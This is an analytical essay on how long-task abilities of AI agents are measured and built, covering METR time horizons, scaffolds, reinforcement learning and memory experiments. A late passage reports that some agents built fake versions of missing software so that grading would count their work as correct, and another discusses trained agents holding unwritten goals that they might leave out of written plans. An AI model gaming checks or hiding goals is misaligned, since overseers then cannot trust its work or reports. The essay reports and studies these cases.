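Cotra, whose 2020 report made the cost of training on long tasks a central question, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she predicted how far time horizons would grow by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up continued. She gave a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

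Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, seven weeks after her forecast, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her predictions for software much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But of the 19 software tasks in the set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She now guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours by then on tasks like METR's.

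Taken at face value, METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January median than to her March guess. The comparison is loose because METR got the figure using harder tasks. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to make tasks of the old kind that were long enough to measure the best agents by December.

She also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful for tasks that long. Fixing one failing test might take an hour, and the work is almost impossible to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it. A month of work on an online shop is easier to divide, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock list, and a written plan may help even someone working alone. Very few tasks seem to be intrinsically a year long, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture might be.

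If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would do the parts, using written records instead of relying on any one agent to remember the whole project. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because human teams benefit from members who understand the whole project in ways their written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But she expected the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because agents can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience for.

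The stronger form of the doubt about many-step action depends partly on whether long work can be divided well into shorter tasks. If it can, a developer needs good notes and agents that stay coherent for a couple of weeks rather than a year. How well the work divides depends on the work itself as much as on the models.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would take. This is the *pⁿ* formula from the argument about compounding errors, with minutes in place of steps. The agent's 50% horizon, *h*, is then its half-life, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

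For an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of 60 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes. METR's curve with a slope of 0.7 gives about 15 minutes. The measured ratio of the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closer to METR's curve, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. His model also fits only one number per agent, while METR's fits two.

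Under this model, an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work only a quarter of the time. Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

By contrast, the success rate of people in METR's data fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave about 6% succeeding at 12 hours. The actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing a part of the task that failed. He also suggested that the data might mix people of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person failed at a constant rate.

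In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He changed his view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a Weibull distribution, in which the success rate is 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, usually around 0.6, while the human *k* was about 0.37.

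For an agent with a 60-minute horizon, the three curves compare as follows.

| | METR's curve (slope 0.7) | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 11% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 38 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

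If its failure rate is constant, this agent has almost no chance of finishing an eight-hour task, while under the other two curves it has about one chance in ten. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve. But Ord reports that, for METR's real data, the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the horizon under METR's. He concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons, although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

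An agent's failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if the agent isn't becoming more reliable. If it is good at some tasks and fails early at others, the tasks it is still working on later will mostly be ones it is good at. GPT-5's results make this explanation plausible, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. The data therefore aren't enough to determine how often agents recover from mistakes during a task.

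The difference between people and agents would matter most on very long tasks, where an agent may do worse than people even if it matches them at its own horizon. Suppose a person and an agent both have a one-hour horizon, with a *k* of 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent. On a 16-hour task, the person would succeed about 14% of the time and the agent about 3%.

The revision did not change the finding that, as models improved, *k* hardly changed and the failure rate fell by about the same factor at every task length. Each doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to a halving of the error rate, which Razied had called an outstanding feat. Developers achieved this every seven months at first, and later more often.

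### Uncertainty in the numbers

The largest source of error is the shortage of long tasks. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of them and estimated the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. Once an agent solves most of the long tasks, too few failures remain to locate its limit, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours.

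A handful of tasks can therefore move the estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all Opus 4.6's drop came from a few public machine-learning research problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is strong on similar problems elsewhere, so the scores are probably genuine.

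Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

Human times are also noisy. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorer in an exam was probably a little lucky. This tends to inflate the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for it lowered them by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. But treating every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours long reduced recent horizons by only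 10 to 15%.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted slope for all lengths. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

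*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3.

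This uncertainty is large for any one model but has a fairly small effect on the trend. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth at the recent rate. If METR's horizons were all 2.3 times too long, the best models would have a horizon of about 12 hours instead of 27, and the graph would otherwise be the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that METR introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, but didn't have the data to test it.

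### Work that is easy to specify

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that software can calculate. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, and the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

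The researchers also tested agents on small jobs from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched their measured horizons when job length was based on the contractors' times, but not when it was based on the maintainers'. By that comparison, an agent with a two-hour horizon can do jobs that take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

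METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it, presumably because work can pass the tests and still be unfit to use. Horizons in subjects other than software have also grown exponentially, but from very different starting points. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that companies' own records show far shorter horizons.

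The November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

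Performance on the design task has improved, however. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful to the staff, so a design could presumably meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because success is hard to score.

Models may be worse at judging research ideas than at software tasks because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which would leave them with less useful practice at judgment. Or judgment may need something that present methods don't supply. The improvement over a year slightly favours the first explanation, but two tasks are too few to decide it. The evidence so far refutes the doubt about many-step action only for well-specified software work. Agents can carry out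 a day or more of such work, but nobody has shown the same for work that includes deciding what would count as success.

### Running time, memory and goals

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code more quickly and have to look up less. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since none of them depends on the others. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

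An agent needs some working memory for that, whether in its context window or in notes. But METR designed its tasks so that neither people nor agents need knowledge from earlier work on the same project. The maintainers who were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors had that knowledge. An agent also starts each attempt at a task without anything it worked out in earlier ones. An agent could therefore reach a very long horizon without any memory that lasts between sessions.

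The agent is also given its goal, as a written instruction at the start. Completing a day-long task is some evidence that an agent can keep to a goal it was given, but not that it would form one itself. The failures are weak evidence about goals, because an agent that abandoned its instructions and an agent that followed them but wrote a faulty program both score zero.

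## What the scaffold adds and what training adds

Developers can add agency through the scaffold or by training the model further. Researchers find out how much each contributes by changing either the model or the scaffold and keeping the other the same.

In 2023, better software around a model looked like a cheap way to make it more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and similar additions. It expressed the benefit of each as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement.

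### One pretrained model, before and after further training

METR (2024) compared the two sources of improvement using 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server or repairing a faulty one. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had only pretrained completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold, with a demonstration in the prompt. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% in the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced about the same gain.

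METR then kept the June version and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of it trained on 8,947 human ratings chose the best. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Auto-GPT and a ready-made version of ReAct did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold.

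The 5% may be too low, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version. METR also chose tasks it expected to suit agents of this level, which may exaggerate the differences. Even so, the result supports the weaker form of the doubt about many-step action. Pretraining alone left GPT-4 a poor agent, and further training of the same network helped more than several months of scaffold improvements.

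### Simple scaffolds against commercial ones

Companies have since put much more work into scaffolds, especially ones for programming such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR measures most time horizons with two scaffolds of its own, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. Some critics suspected that METR's scaffolds made the measured horizons too short.

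METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier measurements using ReAct and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the results to account for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its horizon.

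The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, because people using them normally check on the agent's work, and METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. Elaborate instructions can also cause mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

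*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) instead removed parts of Claude Code, using the newer Claude Opus 5. It took away the file-editing tools, then the shell, and finally replaced the whole program with a version a year older. On 45 hard tasks, every variant came within one task of the normal version's score. The year-old version solved 34 and differed only in cost. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a real difference of several tasks.

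*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with three models whose weights anyone can download. Each model ran in three scaffolds on 642 software problems. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a shell. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
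| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold changed the two stronger models' scores by less than two points, but it changed Inkling's by 7.5 points, about as much as replacing Inkling with Kimi K3 in the simplest scaffold. Across all the runs, the model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the scaffold 0.3%. Both shares are small partly because these agents solved nearly everything, so harder tasks might give different figures. Token use varied more than success did. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved problem in mini-swe-agent and half as many in Pi.

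*BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking work. It ran two models in three scaffolds each, and the choice of scaffold affected quality modestly but running time substantially.

Changing the model inside a simple scaffold has made a much larger difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Across different scaffolds, scores with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while scores with Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. This suggests that better models depend less on the scaffold, at least for programming. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because different teams produced the scores.

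### When the scaffold makes a large difference

An unsuitable scaffold can still hide much of what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%.

Changing the scaffold also made a large difference on the GAIA questions, which require web searches and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts planned for each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that had it act in turn as planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap from 28 points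 to 14.

The ReAct loop also had different tools, so its low score may not be due to the loop. The other two scaffolds shared their tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold scored 75%, while one that wrote a full plan before acting scored 86%. How a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter by itself. But Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the planning step may have supplied something that training normally provides.

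On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds of the three Anthropic models once the faulty runs were left out, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. So the narrowing that the survey found in programming may not extend to other work. The structured scaffolds also helped with compounding errors. After a tool error on a harder question, agents still reached the right answer 57% and 51% of the time in the two structured scaffolds, compared with 38% in the ReAct loop.

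*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in at least one scaffold, though not necessarily the same scaffold for every task. Choosing the best scaffold afterwards gives a model several chances at each task, which inflates its score. Still, the result suggests that many of the failures came from a poor fit between model and scaffold.

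Such mismatches can change which model appears to be best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs on 22 tests and estimated how well two scaffolds agree about the ranking of models. With a large number of tasks, their measure approaches

*M* / (*M* + *I*)

where *M* is the variance between models that persists in every scaffold, and *I* is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. At 1, all scaffolds agree on the ranking. At 0.5, the fit between model and scaffold matters as much as the model. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the test. Many of the tests had results from only two scaffolds, so the low values are a reason for caution more than a precise measurement.

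These results are compatible with METR's near tie. A bad scaffold can lower an agent's score by dozens of points, but once a scaffold gives the model suitable tools and clear feedback, further improvements add little on software tasks. How well an agent uses a long run also depends on the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Some models made much better use of the larger limit than others in the same type of scaffold. The institute couldn't say exactly how much of the success came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

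### How reinforcement learning teaches a long task

Comparing one model with its successor doesn't show which part of training made the difference, because developers change the pretraining and the later training together. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since it can train a model on complete tasks. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times in a scaffold.
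2. A program checks each result, or another model grades it. The outcome is a score, *Q*.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is called the advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug, and only the last attempt passes the tests. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average, 0.25, gives every action in the last attempt an advantage of +0.75 and every action in the others −0.25. If the model opened an irrelevant file during the successful attempt, training reinforces that too. Over many tasks, irrelevant actions turn up about equally often in successful and failed attempts, so their effects roughly cancel, while useful actions turn up more often in successful ones.

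This averaging takes longer when a task has hundreds of actions. For example, one good decision might raise the final score by 1 point out of 100, while everything else in the run makes it vary by about 20 points. After 400 attempts, the random error in the average score would be 20/√400, or 1 point, which is still as large as the decision's effect.

Training is also difficult when success is rare. If a model completes a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that all eight fail. Every score is then zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The attempts also take hours, and their records may not fit in the context window. These are practical versions of Cotra's concern about the effective horizon.

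### KLong

Liu, Ma and colleagues (*KLong*, 2026) describe one way to deal with these problems. They trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce AI research papers. In their main test, PaperBench, an agent reads each of 20 papers, writes its own code without access to the original, and runs the experiments. Another model grades the work against a detailed list of requirements, so incomplete work can earn partial credit. A full attempt can take 12 hours.

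The researchers first taught the model general skills, including programming and search. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt thousands of similar tasks and trained their model to imitate the better attempts. The records of these attempts were too long for the context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. They put the task instructions and the text of the paper at the start of each piece so that the goal was always in the model's context during this training.

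The researchers then trained the model using reinforcement learning with a time limit. They stopped each attempt after two hours and graded whatever the agent had produced, then raised the limit to four hours and later to six. Stopping early and grading partial work both shorten the effective horizon, because the model gets a useful score long before it could finish the task.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
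|---|---|
| General skills | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation also made the agent much more persistent. Its average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The final model scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3), which has nearly ten times as many weights, but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69.8).

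KLong is therefore evidence that further training can teach a model to keep working productively for hours without changing its basic design. That counts against the stronger form of the doubt about many-step action. But nearly three quarters of the gain came from copying Claude, which could already do such work, and KLong doesn't explain how Claude learned to do it. The researchers also adjusted the scaffold, for example by preventing the agent from ending a task too early, but if the scaffold stayed the same across stages, these adjustments can't explain the differences between them.

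The skills carried over only slightly to other tests. With the same scaffold, the model solved 314 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified after reinforcement learning, up from 304 before; 8 of 48 on a hard test of command-line work, up from 7; and 23 of 300 on a security test, up from 15. Chance could explain each gain. Training on one kind of long task may therefore do little to improve performance on others, in which case developers would need a wide variety of long tasks to produce a general agent.

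### The argument over readable goals

Whether agency comes from the scaffold or from training also matters for safety. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents like the characters in Generative Agents would be much safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning. The goals, beliefs and plans of such an agent are English sentences in ordinary files, which the model reads to decide what to do.

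Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that developers of these agents don't have to turn a goal into a numerical reward. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A language model given the instruction in English can distinguish this from stacking. It can also distinguish a goal from a means to it, whereas a system rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys it didn't need. People can also read the agent's plan and stop the agent if the plan is dangerous.

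They illustrated the possible benefit with an earlier estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. He assumed that someone develops AGI and gave probabilities for four steps to a catastrophic loss of control, which multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. If readable goals made the first and third steps ten times less likely and halved the probability of the second, the result would be about 0.05%. With more modest reductions it would be about 2%. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether the argument for readable goals is right, which these calculations don't test.

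Other writers on AI safety reached a similar view by asking where an agent's agency comes from. They were comfortable with fine-tuning a model to be honest and helpful in single answers, but much more worried about training it to succeed at whole tasks in the world, because this could select for goals that nobody wrote down or could read. If a scaffold supplied the agency instead, people could read and edit the goal.

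One objection is that the model inside the scaffold might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to make them misleading. And since its weights don't change in use, it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory files, where people could find it.

That answer is weaker if developers train the model as an agent. The model then practises in scaffolds many thousands of times and can learn from this that its output has effects. Training can also give it tendencies that no file mentions, as Ngo's argument about selection implies. KLong's persistence is a harmless example, because nobody could have predicted from the written goal alone that the agent would work for nine hours instead of one and a half.

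The comparisons support this reply as a description of how agents developed. In METR's comparison, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved agent performance far more than a better scaffold did, and newer models perform much better in scaffolds that are still simple. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that the safest path might be to give agents better memory and tools without making the underlying model much more capable, but they warned that developers would invest in reinforcement learning if it worked better. Their argument may still be correct for the systems they described, but it applies less to agents whose abilities come largely from training.

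There is also some evidence that a clear written goal doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In the software tests by Dan and colleagues, the instructions described the problem to fix. The researchers had cut off internet access, and when agents couldn't download software they needed, a few, including agents based on Opus 5 and Gemini, built a fake version of it. The original grading method would have counted their work as correct. These cases were rare, and some of the agents may only have been trying to get the program to run.

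The researchers look for such behaviour by checking the agents' code and searching the records of their actions, so a readable record is useful even when training supplied much of the agency. Written goals and plans are less reliable than a record of actions, because the model writes them itself. If training gave it a goal that its developers didn't intend, it might leave that goal out.

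## Experiments on memory

Developers have three main remedies for a language model's lack of lasting memory. They can widen the context window, store notes outside the model, or change the weights while the model is in use. If the first two are enough, the stronger form of the doubt is wrong about memory, because both leave the network's basic design unchanged.

### Longer context windows

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Context window and pricing comparison* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as of September 2026. These windows are about 500 times as large as GPT-3's. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

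Filling such a window is expensive for an agent, because the scaffold resends the whole context at every step. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6, however long the request. At that price, 200 steps with a nearly full window would cost about $1,000. Text saved on the servers from the previous step costs a tenth as much, which could cut the total to about $100.

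A model can also have a fact in its context window and fail to use it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text. Every model did worse with the longer text, and the median loss was 10.4 percentage points. Many models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3% to 12%.

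Accuracy also depends on where a fact appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) hid supporting sentences at different places in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three models tested were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle. Better searching may not solve the whole problem, because *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that accuracy falls as the text gets longer even when the model has retrieved the relevant part perfectly.

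*SagaScale* (2026) tested models with questions about whole novels. Most models did worse on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its accuracy. When a book fitted in the context window, giving the model the full text beat a simple search for relevant passages by 10.9% on average, and a search that the model directed itself by 4.4%. So for a text that fits, a long window is often better than retrieval, even with some context rot.

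Work over many turns can be harder than answering questions about a fixed text. In *FronTalk* (2026), models built web pages in response to a series of requests. Limiting Claude Sonnet 4 to 10,000 tokens of context improved its performance on a sample of 12 conversations, presumably because the older text hurt more than it helped. Most models, including some that handled long texts fairly well, also forgot earlier work as they made later changes.

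Many of these results come from models released in 2025, and the test of 26 models on documents stopped at 200,000 tokens, about a fifth of today's largest windows. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well Fable 5.2 uses a full window. They do show that a model's advertised window size is an upper limit on its working memory, and that the amount it can use reliably may be much smaller.

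### Writing, finding and shortening notes

An agent can keep notes that remain available beyond the model's context window. The model or its scaffold writes information to a file or database, such as a fact, a summary or a complete record of events. Later, software finds entries that seem relevant, by matching words or comparing meanings, and adds them to the prompt. The model might also run a search command itself. An agent can fail because it never wrote the note, because the search missed it, or because the model ignored it.

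The scaffold also has to shorten the working record when it nears the limit of the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual form of this compaction, in which the agent pauses, a model writes a summary, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original context. Anything missing from the summary is lost unless the agent can recover it from somewhere else.

Early tests of stored notes used conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, has questions about chats of up to 35 sessions. Mem0 is a system that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later, and Mem0's developers tested it on LoCoMo in 2025. A model using Mem0's notes answered about 67% of questions correctly, compared with 73% when it received the whole conversation, but it answered much faster with the notes. LongMemEval, also from 2024, has 500 questions about longer histories, including facts that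 the user later changed. Chat assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to find the answers in those histories.

But recalling what a user said in March is only a small part of what an agent needs. More recent experiments test whether stored information improves an agent's actions.

### PRO-LONG's complete record

Generative Agents selected memories by a score, and Voyager saved only programs that worked. Both methods can discard something that matters later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by logging every action, along with the agent's brief plan and the result. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, and the agent searches it with ordinary text search or by writing short Python programs.

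One experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games with no stated rules. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to work out how to use ghosts to hold switches open. The score depends on efficiency, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person on a level gets a quarter of the points for it.

Adding the log to the coding agents raised their scores by an average of 18.0 points across three models. The agents without the log could still write their own notes and programs. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Fable 5 reached 94.6% with the log when the researchers let it take up to 2,000 actions per game instead of 500.

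Several further tests suggest that the log caused the gain:

- **Smaller context.** When the researchers made GPT-5.5 compact its context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, it scored 44.3% with the log, slightly more than before. Without the log, its score fell.
- **No other notes.** When they deleted the agent's own files after every call, its score with the log hardly changed (40.7%). Without the log, it fell from 24.0% to 19.9%.
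- **Weaker search.** An agent that could open the log but not search it or run code scored only 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%.

A complete log helped little when the agent could only read it, so better memory depended partly on the model's skill at programming. The gain was concentrated in certain games. In one where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the agent scored 100% with the log and 34.2% without it. The log added little in games where the current board was enough to understand the puzzle.

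In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, the researchers had agents play five games in a row and kept the log from one game to the next. The score estimates the chance that a person who had got that far would win. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi K3's was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. Fox and colleagues report the Kimi result as a 2.2-fold improvement.

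The agents therefore used experience from one game in the next without any change to their weights. But all five games used the same random seed, so the log may have helped partly by recording the layout of that dungeon, whereas a person who becomes good at NetHack can play any dungeon. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence against Byrnes's 2020 claim that new concepts have to get into the weights. The agents in those tests worked out unfamiliar rules and used them to plan, although they only had to learn one small game at a time.

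### Reminders at the right moment

PRO-LONG's agent has to recognise when to check the log. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had already seen an important fact but acted as if they hadn't. In one customer-service test, a user claimed Gold status with an airline. The agent looked up the account, which listed the user as an ordinary member, but still paid compensation based on the user's claim.

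The proposed remedy is a second agent that watches the first. At every step, the second agent reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts, rules and failed attempts. It then sends the first agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In the airline case, it reminded the first agent to rely on verified records.

| Test | Model doing the work | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
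| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 customer-service tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in every case, so Sonnet got help from a stronger model. When Opus helped another copy of itself on Terminal-Bench, the gain was only two tasks out of 85, which could be due to chance.

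Another comparison, in which the researchers removed the memory store so the second agent could only comment on recent messages, raises the same concern. Sonnet still solved 60.8% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 61.2% for the full system in the same set of comparisons. By that measure, advice from Opus explains nearly all the gain. The memory store looks more useful if airline, retail and telecoms tasks count equally, which gives averages of 64.3% with it, 61.0% without it and 57.5% with no help. I think a fair test of reminders would use equally capable models for both roles, as the Opus comparison did.

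*MemSidecar*, the system in Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, also takes the job of remembering away from the main agent. It has two modes:

- **Hooks** attaches a condition to each memory. For example, a note about running the tests before releasing a program appears when the agent is about to release one.
- **Foresight** predicts at the start of a task what the agent will need to look up, and retrieves it in the background.

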